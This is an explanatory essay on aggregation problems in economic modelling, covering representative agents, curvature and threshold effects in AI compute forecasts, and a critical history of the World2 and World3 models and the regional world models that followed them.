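The weight w_i is how much actor i's input has typically risen for each one-unit rise in the total. Suppose one developer earns an extra $3 for each extra dollar of compute, another earns $1, and the first has accounted for 80% of past growth in compute. The estimate is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or $2.60. If future growth splits evenly between them, the true figure is $2, and a forecast of the extra revenue will be 30% too high. Welsch and Kuh (1974) point out in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data* that this error, called aggregation bias,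 disappears if the responses vary at random around a common average. This is because the developers that grow fastest are then no more likely than others to have high responses.

A total may misrepresent its parts even when every actor responds equally, if the actors share an influence that the equation leaves out. In *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, Pakes (1979) compared research spending relative to output with past growth at 433 American manufacturing firms in four industries. Within each industry, firms that had grown faster spent somewhat more on research relative to output, but past growth explained only 2% to 4% of the variation. A statistical test did not detect a difference between the responses in the four industries. Across the industry averages, though, the response was about 27 times as large, and past growth explained 99% of the variation.

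Four averages are very few data points, but a gap that size is hard to dismiss. Pakes attributes it to influences shared by all firms in an industry. In AI, published algorithms are one such influence. If every laboratory doubles its research and learns from the others, the industry gains more than the firm-level relation would predict. A relation fitted to industry totals may then forecast the industry well but greatly overstate what one laboratory would gain by spending more on its own.

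### One household for everyone

Kirman went beyond the aggregation conditions and argued that the representative agent deserved "a decent burial". His four objections apply to AI models to different degrees.

The most basic problem is that sensible individual choices needn't add up to a sensible total. In the 1970s, Sonnenschein, Debreu and Mantel showed that even if every consumer behaves as textbooks assume, very little is guaranteed about total demand except that it changes without jumps, satisfies the economy's overall budget and depends only on relative prices. A population can choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which a textbook consumer never does. Kirman and Koch proved that the problem remains even if everybody has the same preferences and almost the same income.

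He also objected to using a representative agent to predict the effects of policy, because policies often affect people differently. Kupiec and Sharpe studied a proposal to make stock market investors put up more of their own money. The rule would have constrained only some investors, so the representative investor who matched the market before the rule no longer matched it afterwards. A limit on very large training runs would cause the same problem in an aggregate model of AI, since it would constrain only a few laboratories.

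The representative agent can also mislead about welfare. In an example Jerison constructed in 1984, the agent buys exactly what the population buys in total, yet the agent prefers one situation to another while every individual has the opposite preference. GATE avoids this by measuring the utility of average consumption, which in effect treats everyone as consuming the same amount. Its welfare figure therefore can't show whether automation makes most people better off.

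Kirman's last objection is that when a model with one agent fits the data badly, either its theory of behaviour or the assumption of a single agent may be wrong. American consumption looked too smooth for a single household that planned ahead, and economists proposed elaborate forms of planning to explain this. Clarida produced the same smoothness in a model of simple households that differed only in age. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of varied households and tried to explain its totals as the decisions of a single household. That household would have needed unstable preferences, or preferences of a shape that economists normally rule out.

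Kirman cites Stoker for two cases in which a single agent makes sense, when everyone reacts in the same way to a small change and when everyone decides using only aggregate variables. The second case could describe laboratories that all set their budgets by the size of the world AI market. Jackson and Yariv later found a stricter condition in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. An agent whose preferences have the same structure as those of a varied population can exist only if utility is linear in what people receive. GATE's household values each extra dollar less than the one before, so it can't represent people who differ in how quickly that value falls.

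These arguments are less of a problem for a model that explicitly assumes a planner. If the question is what a coordinated world would do, the planner's aims don't have to be derived from those of real companies. The arguments matter when someone uses the planner's investments to predict what competing companies will do.

### Curved relations and thresholds

If each actor's output is a linear function of its input, with the same slope for every actor, moving a unit of input from one actor to another leaves total output unchanged. If the function is curved, moving input usually changes the total, even when every actor has the same curve. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error from using only the average input. When each extra unit of input adds less than the one before, the average of the actors' outputs is at most the output of an actor with the average input. When each extra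 unit adds more, the inequality reverses.

Suppose output is the square root of compute and two laboratories have 1 and 9 units. Their outputs are 1 and 3, which average 2. A laboratory with the average compute of 5 would produce about 2.24, so using the average gives an answer that is 12% too high. For smooth curves, the size of the error is roughly

average output − output at the average input ≈ ½ × curvature × variance of the inputs

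where curvature is the second derivative, or how fast the slope changes. An average is therefore safe when actors are similar or the relation is nearly straight over the range they occupy.

Curvature also prevents a modeller from copying a parameter for the whole world into each part. In GATE's rule for research, progress rises with spending to the power 0.14. If a modeller splits the world's budget equally among five laboratories, keeps 0.14 for each and adds up their progress, the total becomes 5 × (1/5)^0.14, about four times as high, even though total spending is unchanged. The modeller would have to estimate a new exponent for individual laboratories, or specify how many of their discoveries overlap.

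A threshold is an extreme case of curvature, because output stays at zero until the input reaches some level. Suppose world compute starts at 100 units and doubles every year, and a training run that produces some new capability needs 1,600 units. Suppose also, for now, that a laboratory can devote all its compute to the run.

| Who does the training run | Compute now | Growth needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
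| Whole world, pooled | 100 | 16-fold | 4 years |
| Leader with half of the total | 50 | 32-fold | 5 years |
| Leader with a quarter | 25 | 64-fold | 6 years |

The general rule comes from setting the leader's future compute equal to the requirement:

share × world compute now × 2^(years / doubling time) = compute required

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for the number of years gives

years = doubling time × log2(compute required / world compute now) + doubling time × log2(1 / share)

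The first term is the wait if all the compute were pooled, so the delay from splitting it up is the doubling time multiplied by log2(1/share). Each halving of the leader's share adds one doubling time to the delay. If the leader has about a tenth of the world's compute, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, and the total triples every year, the delay is about two years.

Because the shares in this example are fixed, world compute can still predict the date exactly. For a leader with a quarter of the total, the modeller just has to compare world compute with 6,400 rather than 1,600.

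If the leader's share of compute changes, the delay depends on its share at the time of the run, not on today's share. A leader whose share grows from a quarter to a half within five years can do the run in year 5, while one whose share falls to an eighth has to wait until year 7. No leader can do the run before year 4, when it would be possible if all compute were pooled. Using only part of its compute for the run has the same effect as having a smaller share, so a leader with a quarter share that uses half of its compute also has to wait until year 7.

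When laboratories share ideas, they reach transformative AI sooner, and the leader's delay relative to a pooled world shrinks. Suppose compute doubles every year, and better algorithms, which every laboratory learns immediately, halve the compute required every year. Effective compute then quadruples every year. A pooled world reaches the requirement in two years and a leader with a quarter of the compute reaches it in three, which cuts the delay from two years to one. If laboratories keep their ideas secret, and the leader's own research halves its requirement only every two years, the leader needs four years and the delay is again two years.

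Copies of a trained AI system can run in many companies' data centres at once, and for most purposes their work adds up. The world total may therefore be the right measure of how much work AI can do, even when it shouldn't be used to predict when somebody will train a better system.

### Growth that rises although no part accelerates

Changing shares can also make a total speed up. Suppose a quarter of world output grows by 20% a year, perhaps because those industries use AI heavily, and the rest grows by 2%. World growth in the first year is

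0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%

After ten years the fast part has grown 6.2-fold and the slow part 1.2-fold, so the fast part makes up about 63% of output. World growth has doubled to about 13.3% because of this change in composition, while each part's own growth rate has stayed constant.

A forecaster who extends the initial 6.5% growth rate for ten years underestimates final output by about 24%. Extrapolating the acceleration instead overestimates later output. Fitting Roodman's curve to the start and end of this decade gives an exponent of about 0.8, well above his 0.55, and implies that output becomes infinite roughly ten years later, even though growth in this imaginary world can never exceed 20%. Roodman's long series may well contain real acceleration, but a forecaster can't distinguish it from a shift in shares using only the total.

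The example also assumes that relative prices stay the same. If the fast part's products became about 15% cheaper each year relative to everything else, its share of spending would remain a quarter and measured world growth would stay at 6.5%. Spending matters because, under Hulten's theorem, an industry's sales relative to GDP determine how much its productivity gains add to the total. If the fast part's share of spending shrank, world growth would fall.

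### When errors cancel

The discussion so far has assumed that each part's equation is known. In practice, nobody knows enough about each firm to write its equation correctly, and Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued in 1960 that this can make the total more reliable. Errors about individual firms partly cancel when added up, and the resulting gain in forecast accuracy may outweigh the aggregation bias.

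Grunfeld and Griliches's paper went against economists' strong preference for disaggregation. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, quotes Robert Solow, who called the belief in disaggregation one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices" and cited the paper approvingly, though he wanted more evidence. In two of their cases, an equation for totals explained more than the equations for the parts, which contradicted one of Theil's theorems. Zellner set out to explain the discrepancy. He accepted that detailed data contain more information than their sum, as Orcutt and Rivlin had pointed out, and one would expect some of that extra information to help with prediction.

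The arithmetic of cancellation is simple if errors are independent:

percentage error in the total = percentage error for each actor × square root of (sum of squared shares)

If 100 firms are of equal size and the forecast for each has a typical error of 10%, the typical error in the total is 1% when the errors are independent. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the forecaster has misjudged something that affects every firm, the typical error in the total is about 7%, and adding more firms hardly reduces it.

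Unequal sizes also limit the benefit. Suppose one AI developer accounts for half of the industry and ten others for 5% each. The error in the total is then about 5%, compared with 3% for eleven equal developers. Welsch and Kuh similarly conclude that responses estimated from totals become very precise as the aggregate grows only if no single actor holds a large share of the input. They note that firm sizes are usually heavily skewed, which is the opposite of what this requires.

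Welsch and Kuh's analysis also explains what Grunfeld and Griliches called "synchronization". If sixteen equal firms raise and lower their inputs together, movements in the total input are sixteen times as large as one firm's. Independent noise grows only fourfold, so the relation between input and output is four times as clear in the total. That favours aggregate data on AI, since the leading laboratories have all expanded at once. However, Welsch and Kuh assume that each firm's response is related to those of only a limited number of others, and they warn that a few rivals watching each other closely could easily violate this assumption. A handful of AI laboratories that react to each other's releases and budgets look much more like those rivals than like a large group of independent firms.

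Tests on real data have given mixed results. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, studied employment in forty British industries and firmly rejected the hypothesis that the total could replace the parts without loss. But the aggregate equation predicted total manufacturing employment marginally better than the separate equations, which did much better for the whole economy. Recent theory also describes a trade-off. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (2026) shows that adding up series can discard information about recessions, but that using separate series means estimating more parameters. In *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), each part should have its own coefficients if the bias from ignoring differences between parts is large relative to the estimation error from allowing for them.

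### Smooth totals from rigid firms

Differences between actors can make a total easier to model. If a hundred identical firms would all buy an AI tool once its price fell below $1,000, adoption would jump from zero to a hundred at once. If each firm had a different price threshold, adoption would rise in a hundred small steps that look like a smooth curve. Although Kirman was hostile to the representative agent, he thought such differences might save standard models of total demand. The smoothing needs many actors, because five laboratories with different thresholds would still produce five visible jumps.

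Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that the same thing can happen in production. Imagine a hundred firms that each make one product a day and sell it for $100. The first needs one hour of labour, the second two hours, and so on up to a hundred. No firm can vary its method, so each either operates or closes. At a wage of $1 an hour, all of them can cover their costs, and the average product takes 50.5 hours. At $2, only the first fifty can cover their costs, and the average falls to 25.5 hours. The average falls because the labour-intensive firms have closed, but an economist who saw only the totals would conclude that producers had found ways to use less labour.

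Houthakker proved that if firms' input requirements follow a Pareto distribution, which is heavily skewed, their total output follows a Cobb–Douglas function. An aggregate production function can therefore describe an economy in which no individual firm has that function. GATE uses the Cobb–Douglas form to combine labour with capital.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, apply the idea to AI. In their model a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also give AI several consecutive steps and have a worker check only the last one. Such a chain saves checking time but is less likely to succeed, because AI has to get every step right, and the firm repeats the chain until it does:

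expected time for a chain = time to check the last step / (product of the success probabilities of all its steps)

In one example, AI succeeds at the three steps of a chain with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, and checking the last step takes 4 units of time. If AI does all three steps, the chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or about 15.6 units. Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step too, even though a worker would be faster if that step were done separately.

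Once it has chosen its arrangement, a firm needs checking labour and manual labour in fixed proportions. All firms have access to the same AI, but some turn out to use it more effectively than others, and a firm produces only if its effectiveness is high enough to cover its wages. With the price of output set to 1, the condition is

effectiveness ≥ cost of checking per unit / (1 − cost of manual labour per unit)

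where the checking cost is what the firm would pay if AI never failed. If checking costs 0.3 and manual labour 0.4, firms with an effectiveness of at least 0.5 produce. If checking falls to 0.2, the cutoff drops to a third. The firms that enter are worse at using AI and need more checking for each unit of output, so the economy uses relatively more checking labour although no firm has changed its proportions. Demirer and colleagues show that, for a suitable distribution of effectiveness, the totals satisfy

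output = [θ_A × (checking labour)^ρ + θ_M × (manual labour)^ρ + (1 − θ_A − θ_M) × (capital)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here the two θs are weights, and a negative ρ means the inputs are hard to substitute for one another. Economists call this function a constant elasticity of substitution function, and it is the usual form for studying automation in a whole economy.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that firms choose their arrangements before they know how effective they will be, so they all choose the same one, and that capital is equally productive everywhere. Demirer and colleagues also start from the function they want and work out the distribution of effectiveness that produces it. They can do this for any negative ρ, so the result doesn't support any particular value, such as GATE's −0.65, which in any case describes substitution between tasks. Because manual labour per unit of output is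 the same at every firm and capital is fixed, the function has been shown to hold only along a single path through the possible combinations of the three inputs.

The aggregate function also leaves out details that affect how firms respond to better AI. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two easier steps are adjacent, AI does both and the total falls to about 24. Half the steps are suited to AI in each case, so a modeller who knew only that share could not predict whether a firm would use AI. The weights in the aggregate function also depend on how firms have arranged their work. If AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains and firms reorganise around them, weights estimated before the change will no longer be correct.

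## What was wrong with the first one-region world models?

In July 1970 the engineer Jay Forrester presented a computer model of the world to the Club of Rome, an international group of about 75 people who wanted solutions to global problems. Hecox (1976) recounts in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the Club then set up a larger study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation. Forrester published his own version, World2, in 1971. A team of seventeen led by his colleague Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented the results in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972.

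Both models treat the world as a single region. Critics objected to this and to nearly everything else about the models, but many of their objections would have applied equally to a model with ten regions.

### Stocks, flows and the reference run

World2 follows five quantities: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. World3 has five sectors along similar lines (population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution), with much more detail inside each. Both use Forrester's method, system dynamics, which represents the world as stocks that fill and drain:

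new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Births add to the population and deaths reduce it. Investment adds to industrial capital, and wear and tear reduces it. The stock of nonrenewable resources has no inflow, so it can only fall.

The flows depend on the stocks, which creates feedback loops, or chains of causes that lead back to where they started. Factories produce goods, some of which are used to build more factories, so capital grows exponentially. Other loops limit growth. If the population rises and nothing else changes, there is less food per person, more people die, and the population falls again.

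The writer Brian Hayes translated World3 into a modern programming language for his American Scientist article *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). He found about 150 equations, but only 12 of them track stocks and 21 track flows. Most of the model's complexity lies in the rest, which calculate how one part of the world influences another. For example, it takes about a dozen steps to get from the stock of hospitals and other services to the death rate. The model also has more than 400 constants and starting values.

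In the reference run, which covers 1900 to 2100 with the default settings, the world exhausts its nonrenewable resources by the middle of the 21st century. Industry, food production and population then decline steeply, mainly because mining needs more capital as the remaining resources become harder to extract. For example, if the world's factories produce 100 units a year, of which 20 go into new factories, and wear and tear destroys 15, capital grows by 5. If mining later takes up 40% of the capital, the rest produces only 60 units. At the same rate of investment, 12 go into new factories and 15 still wear out, so capital shrinks by 3. Farms then get fewer tractors and less fertiliser, and health services deteriorate.

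Population responds late, so the modelled world overshoots, meaning that it grows past the level it can sustain and then falls back. According to *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992), industrial output per person in the baseline of the team's 1992 update peaks around 2010, but population keeps growing until about 2035 and then falls by more than half by 2100.

The World3 team wanted to find general patterns of behaviour, not to predict particular years. *The Limits to Growth* compares this to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will slow down, turn and fall, without knowing how high it will go. The distinction is sensible, but the team did not always keep to it. Nordhaus quotes their claim that growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

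Suppose there were ten copies of World3, each with a tenth of the world's people, land, capital and resources, and with its curves rescaled to match. If the copies didn't trade and nobody moved between them, all ten would rise and collapse together, and their total would match the original run exactly. Any fault that remains in the ten copies therefore can't be due to having only one region.

### No inventions and no prices

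The Yale economist William Nordhaus made the best-known attack on World2 in *World dynamics* (1973), an article subtitled "measurement without data". He explained his objections more informally in an interview for *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). Economists had found that output per unit of input (labour, capital, land and resources together) had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for about a century, but in Forrester's model it did not rise.

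The World3 team did test more favourable assumptions. When they doubled the initial stock of resources, industry grew for longer, but the extra production caused so much pollution that growth ended in collapse a few decades later. The team took this as evidence that the collapse did not depend on one doubtful number.

However, doubling a stock is very different from assuming steady progress. Nordhaus said that World2 started with 400 years of resources at current rates of use. If use grows at a constant rate, the stock lasts for

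years until exhaustion = ln(1 + growth rate × 400) / growth rate

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to a world whose output grows by 4% a year, ignoring all of World2's other feedbacks.

| Assumption | Years until exhaustion |
|---|---|
| Resource use grows with output | 71 |
| Same, with twice the stock | 87 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 2% a year | 110 |
| Use per unit of output falls by 4% a year | 400 |

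Doubling the stock makes it last only 16 years longer. But if use per unit of output fell by at least 4.25% a year, total use would shrink fast enough for 400 years' supply never to run out. Nordhaus makes the same point about the team's tests in general, that larger stocks and higher farm yields postpone a limit but do not remove the assumptions that make decline inevitable.

He also worked out how much technical progress would be enough. In his simple model of the world economy, the elasticities of output are 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital, 0.1 for natural resources and 0.1 for land. The amount of land is fixed, and capital grows in step with output. Output per person rises if

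technical progress > 0.2 × population growth + 0.1 × rate at which resource use declines

The 0.2 is the combined elasticity of land and resources, which do not grow with the population. Nordhaus assumed that population grows by 1% a year and that resource use falls by 0.5% a year as the stock runs down, so the right-hand side is 0.25%. Total factor productivity in developed countries had grown by about 1% to 2% a year, several times the required rate. Without technical progress, output per person in this model falls by about 0.3% a year and is 27% lower after a century. With progress of 1% a year, it reaches two and a half times its starting level over the same period.

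Nordhaus's result also depends on the assumption that labour and capital can substitute for scarce resources without limit, which keeps the elasticity of output to resources at 0.1 however scarce they become. If each unit of output requires some minimum amount of a resource, that elasticity rises towards 1 as the resource runs short. Setting the elasticity to 1 for resources and 0 for everything else in his condition raises the required rate of progress sixfold, to 1.5% a year, which is well within the historical range rather than far below it. The ease of substitution matters here for much the same reason that ρ matters in GATE.

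Nordhaus recognised this and listed essential resources among four "lethal conditions" that lead to stagnation or collapse without suitable technical progress. He thought critics would have overstated their case if they had called collapse impossible. By 1992 he considered the dispute an empirical one, about how quickly technology improves and how easily producers can switch materials. A calculation with a different formula cannot settle that, but it does show that the collapse follows from the assumptions about technology and substitution, not from the planet being finite.

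The 1992 update only partly fixed this. It lowered the curve for resource use per unit of output, because actual use per unit had fallen over the previous twenty years, and it let industry invest in pollution control. But it then kept the lowered curve fixed until 2100, which ruled out any further improvement in resource efficiency.

In the 1974 interview, Nordhaus made the related complaint that nobody in Forrester's world reacts as resources run out. Prices do not rise, firms do not economise or recycle, and people behave like "dumb lemmings". This is a little unfair as a criticism of World3, where mining needs more and more capital, which acts as a rising cost. But the higher cost only takes capital from the rest of industry. In a real economy, it would also give manufacturers a reason to use less copper or switch to aluminium.

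Nordhaus accepted, however, that prices do not protect clean air or water, which nobody owns, and that a price can signal an absolute shortage without preventing it. In one example, he assumed that adding 600 billion tons of carbon to the atmosphere would be catastrophic and that emissions per unit of output could not fall. Because natural processes remove carbon slowly, the world could then sustain emissions only about a quarter above their 1992 level, so output could grow by no more than that. He did not claim that these assumptions were realistic.

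World3's lack of inventions and prices does not come from using a single region, since ten copies of the model, one per region, would lack them too. Much of the criticism from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex is also not about the number of regions. Its critique, *Models of Doom* (Cole, 1973), argued that human ingenuity could overcome the supposed limits. This is a disagreement about the rate of innovation, which dividing the world into regions does not resolve.

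### One resource and one pollutant

World3 combines coal, oil, iron, aluminium and every other nonrenewable material into a single stock of "resource units". Its single pollutant represents long-lived substances that spread around the world, such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. Hayes lists this among the main complaints against the model.

Materials can be added together only if they can replace one another. Suppose the world uses one unit of metal and one unit of fuel a year, and has 40 units of metal and 760 units of fuel left. The combined stock of 800 units would last 400 years. This is correct if industry can use either material for any purpose. If industry needs both, production stops after 40 years, with 90% of the combined stock unused. If a third, nearly unlimited material can replace both, 400 years is much too short.

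Lumping resources together can therefore make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic. In the interview, Nordhaus gave examples of both errors. He expected petroleum to run out long before World2's 400 years if use continued at the current rate, whereas the materials for some kinds of nuclear fusion were practically inexhaustible. (Commercial fusion has still not arrived, so the second example depends on a technology that the world does not yet have.)

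*The Limits to Growth* replies to this kind of objection by arguing that each resource will follow the same general pattern at its own level and rate. That may be true, but if twenty materials run short in different decades, industry has time to replace the first before the second becomes scarce. In a model with a single stock, all materials become scarce at once, and industry has nothing to switch to.

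This fault comes from aggregating materials rather than places. Splitting the model into ten regions would not remove it if each region still had one generic resource, but a one-region model with twenty separate resources would avoid it.

But more detail doesn't necessarily change the result. World3 split World2's broad quantities into much more detailed sectors, and Hecox quotes a report from the summer of 1971 that none of the changes had made a major difference to the crisis forecasts. The team could take this as a sign that the result was robust, but the forecasts would also be similar if both models had the same decisive assumptions about technology and resources.

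### Equations without measurements

Nordhaus complained that Forrester had taken none of World2's 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships from data or empirical studies. Ugo Bardi, a chemist and a strong defender of the models, rejects this in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). He says Forrester and the World3 team adjusted their constants to historical data, though their graphs did not show it. Cole's chapter in *Models of Doom* examined the data closely and found some of the approximations poor and some of the data insufficient, but according to Bardi it never claimed that the models had no data.

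Nordhaus's accusation was too sweeping, and in 1992 he wrote that the team seemed to have calibrated some of World3's equations, such as those for population. But adjusting constants until a model roughly follows history is a weak test of the model, because a modeller with more than 400 numbers to choose may find many combinations that fit the years from 1900 to 1970 and diverge afterwards.

The form of an equation can also be a guess. In World3, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. Hayes asks what would happen if health services disappeared. If the model added the four influences, life expectancy would lose only the contribution from health services, but if it multiplied them, life expectancy would fall to zero. World3 multiplies them and then keeps the result between 20 and 80 years, which is a reasonable fix but not a rule based on measurements.

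Modellers who work this way have a serious defence. In *Groping in the dark*, Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann (1982) retell a fable about a man who has lost his key at home but looks for it outside because the light is better. They use it to describe a dispute between a specialist, who works where the data are good, and a global modeller, who looks for answers where the important problems are. The modeller thinks that acting on an imperfect model may be better than waiting for a good one that comes too late. At the conference behind the book, modellers from several groups agreed that social and political forces would shape the future most, and that their models represented these forces worst. They disagreed about what to do when data on a crucial factor were missing.

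Leaving a poorly measured factor out of a model sets its effect to zero, which can be further from the truth than a rough guess. Suppose a one-unit rise in some factor changes the outcome by 10. A modeller who guesses 15 is wrong by 5, and one who leaves the factor out is wrong by 10. For a single factor like this, a guess is closer to the truth than zero if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. That condition is not very demanding, so Donella Meadows and her co-editors have a good argument for including factors whose direction is known.

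The argument is weaker if even the direction of a factor's effect is uncertain, or if dozens of guesses feed into one another. A modeller can still include the factor, but should show how the results change across its plausible range. John Sterman, himself a leading system dynamics researcher, has called it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or available statistical tools. The World3 team ran many alternative scenarios, but Hayes notes that they did not statistically analyse the errors in their inputs.

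This mattered because Forrester used his model to give advice. In testimony to a congressional committee in the 1970s, he recommended less investment in industrialisation and food production to slow population growth. Allen (1975), writing for the research organisation RAND, concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated the model's value as a policy tool. A poorly supported equation may be good enough to suggest a research question, but recommending less food production requires much better evidence.

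Missing data would also be a problem in a regional model, and probably a bigger one, because ten separately estimated copies of World3 would need more than 4,000 constants.

### Can countries today show the world's future?

The sharpest exchange over data was about population. Nordhaus told Oltmans that in Forrester's model population grows faster as people become richer, whereas almost every empirical study had found the opposite. If the studies were right, leaving this effect out of the model would have been better than including it with the wrong sign.

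Nordhaus changed one relationship in a simplified version of World2. When population growth stayed near zero or turned slightly negative, the model produced more affluence than the world had ever had, instead of decline.

As evidence, his 1973 article plotted birth rates against national income for several countries. He compared these data with a curve from World2 showing how population responds to higher consumption of goods other than food. The curve fit the data badly. But Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that the two were not comparable. The curve came from a single equation, with food, crowding and pollution held constant, while in the data all of these varied with income. When they ran the whole model, birth rates changed with income in roughly the way the data showed.

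A small example shows how both sides' figures could be right. Suppose that

yearly population growth per 1,000 people = 20 + 4 × goods − 6 × crowding

where goods and crowding are index numbers. With crowding held constant, one more unit of goods raises growth by 4. But if each extra unit of goods has always come with an extra unit of crowding, the data will show growth falling by 2. Plotting the +4 from the equation against the −2 from the data and declaring a contradiction would be a mistake.

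So Forrester, Low and Mass were right about the comparison. Bardi agrees, and he reports that Myrtveit reached the same conclusion in *The World Model Controversy* (2005). But the reply does not show that World2 had the right explanation. In the example, population growth slows because of crowding. The same data would also fit if growth slowed because richer people have more schooling and better contraception. The two explanations would give opposite forecasts for a future in which people become richer but not more crowded.

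World3 was less open to this criticism, because in it more services per person improve education and family planning, and industrial growth affects the social causes of fertility after a long delay. In the interview, Nordhaus said he "thought" his objection applied to World3 as well, but he was mainly discussing World2, since only World2 was generally available at the time.

A larger problem is that both sides relied on differences between countries to study how the whole world changes over time. Nordhaus used these differences to judge a model, and the World3 team used them to build theirs. For example, *The Limits to Growth* illustrates the effect of food on life expectancy with a graph in which each point is one country in 1953. The book's curve for resource use starts with poor societies and continues past the level of the average American in 1970.

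The average person in the world had never been as rich as the average American, so world history contained no observations for that part of the curve. The team's best available evidence of what might happen at higher incomes came from countries at different stages of development. But comparing countries can mislead about the future in at least two ways.

First, the whole curve relating food to life expectancy may move. Suppose people in a well-fed country live 25 years longer than people in a poorly fed one. Better medicine may explain part of the gap. If cheap vaccines then reach the poorly fed country, its people will live longer without eating more, and every point on the graph will shift upwards. The World3 team acknowledged in a footnote that they had not corrected the graph for health care and similar influences.

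The second difficulty is that countries can trade with each other, but the world has no one to trade with. A rich country can import its metals and buy goods from polluting factories abroad, so someone looking only at its own mines and rivers might conclude that wealth puts little pressure on nature. If every country became equally rich, some of them would still have to mine the metals. A relationship that holds for each country while the others stay the same may not hold when they all change together.

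Following many countries over several decades helps with the first problem, because a researcher can compare each country with its own past and estimate how far the whole curve has moved. It helps much less with the second, because even a long record would contain no example of a world in which everyone was rich.

### What a world average hides

World3 has one population, with the average characteristics of everyone on Earth. The team admitted that this left out national boundaries, trade balances and migration, and said that inequality in food and capital appeared only implicitly, in the data behind the curves. This works if the shares of food and capital stay fixed, because a curve fitted to the world of 1970 already reflects how unequal that world was. The curve will become inaccurate if food or capital moves between rich and poor countries.

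The team argued that a single region kept the model understandable, and that basic relationships between people, food and capital were the same everywhere. The first reason is good, but the second isn't enough, because World3's relationships are curved. Suppose life expectancy is 40 years with 3,000 units of food per person, 60 years with 6,000 and 66 years with 9,000. If half the world's people have 3,000 units each and the other half have 9,000, average life expectancy is 53 years. A model that starts from the average of 6,000 units gives 60 years, even though the same curve applies to everyone.

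A one-region model also makes every part of the world decline at the same time. If half the world halved its output in 2030 and the other half did so in 2070, world output would fall by a quarter in 2030 and by a third of what remained in 2070. World3 can only produce a single, deeper collapse. It would leave out the early disaster in the first half of the world and exaggerate the later one, and it could not represent the second half sending food to the first.

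These faults do disappear once the ten copies of World3 have different starting conditions and can trade, so they result from using a single region. The World3 team hoped that others would build models to study such details, and Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel published a model with regional differences in 1974. But splitting up the world would not alone have prevented the collapse. If every region still had a fixed stock of resources and no technical progress, the regions would decline at different times, and trade could delay the worst shortages only until the last region with resources to sell had run out.

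## What did dividing the world into regions gain and cost?

In 1972 leading members of the Club of Rome began to look for a successor to World3. They wanted a model that would divide the world into interdependent regions, produce more practical advice for governments, and draw more on hard data and established theory. The MIT group could have built it, but many scientists distrusted system dynamics and some people saw the group as zealots for ending growth, so a new team had a better chance of a fair hearing.

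The engineers Mihajlo Mesarovic, in Cleveland, and Eduard Pestel, in Hannover, took on the project and published *Mankind at the Turning Point* in 1974. Over the next three years, teams in Argentina, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and the United States presented five more regional models. In 1978 the builders of these models and of World3 compared their experiences at a conference in Austria. *Groping in the Dark*, edited by Donella Meadows and two colleagues, contains their answers to a common questionnaire and the editors' comparison of the seven models. Meadows had worked on World3, and another of the editors, John Richardson, had worked on Mesarovic and Pestel's model.

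### Ten regions that trade

Mesarovic and Pestel grouped countries into ten regions by location and by similarity in culture, politics and economic development. For each region, the computer calculates the population, its demand for food, and how much the region can import and export. It then balances trade and payments across the regions, allows for aid and loans, and repeats the sequence for the next period. Regions affect each other only through these broad economic flows. The model could also describe one region's economy in more detail, but its users normally ignored that detail when they looked at the whole world.

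The user makes most of the policy choices in the model, entering a decision for a region and seeing the results. The ten regions are therefore mainly sets of accounts, not governments that react to one another.

Mesarovic and Pestel compared a policy to stabilise South Asia's population from 1990 with the same policy begun in 1995. The two population curves hardly differ through 2025, but the five-year delay leads to as many as 150 million additional child deaths, an average of about 5 million a year from 1995 to 2025. The totals presumably stay close because many of the extra children born during the delay die young, so even the region's own population figure doesn't reflect most of the harm.

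The 150 million is an upper figure that depends on the model's assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how many children a real delay would have killed. It is better evidence of what a one-region model leaves out. In World3, South Asian children in effect share the world's average food supply, so surpluses elsewhere hide a shortage in their region. Mesarovic made the same point in his answers to the questionnaire. He thought that whether food would be available where people lacked it mattered more than whether farmers could meet the world's average needs.

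Dividing the world into regions also let Mesarovic and Pestel compare how oil prices affect importers and exporters. In their model, if the price stays fixed at a very low level, rich regions keep burning oil until it suddenly runs out, and their economies then shrink drastically. At a higher price, which Mesarovic and Pestel call optimal, these regions adapt gradually, and both they and the oil exporters end up better off. Raising the price further leaves everyone worse off. World3 could not make this comparison because it treats the world as a single region, which has nobody to export oil to.

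### Different divisions for different questions

The later teams divided the world in very different ways, largely because they wanted to answer different questions.

| Model | Regions | Sectors | Main question | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesarovic–Pestel | 10 | Several, in varying detail | What would a given policy do? | Results to 2025 |
| Bariloche | 4 | 5 | Could every region meet basic needs? | 1960 to 2060 |
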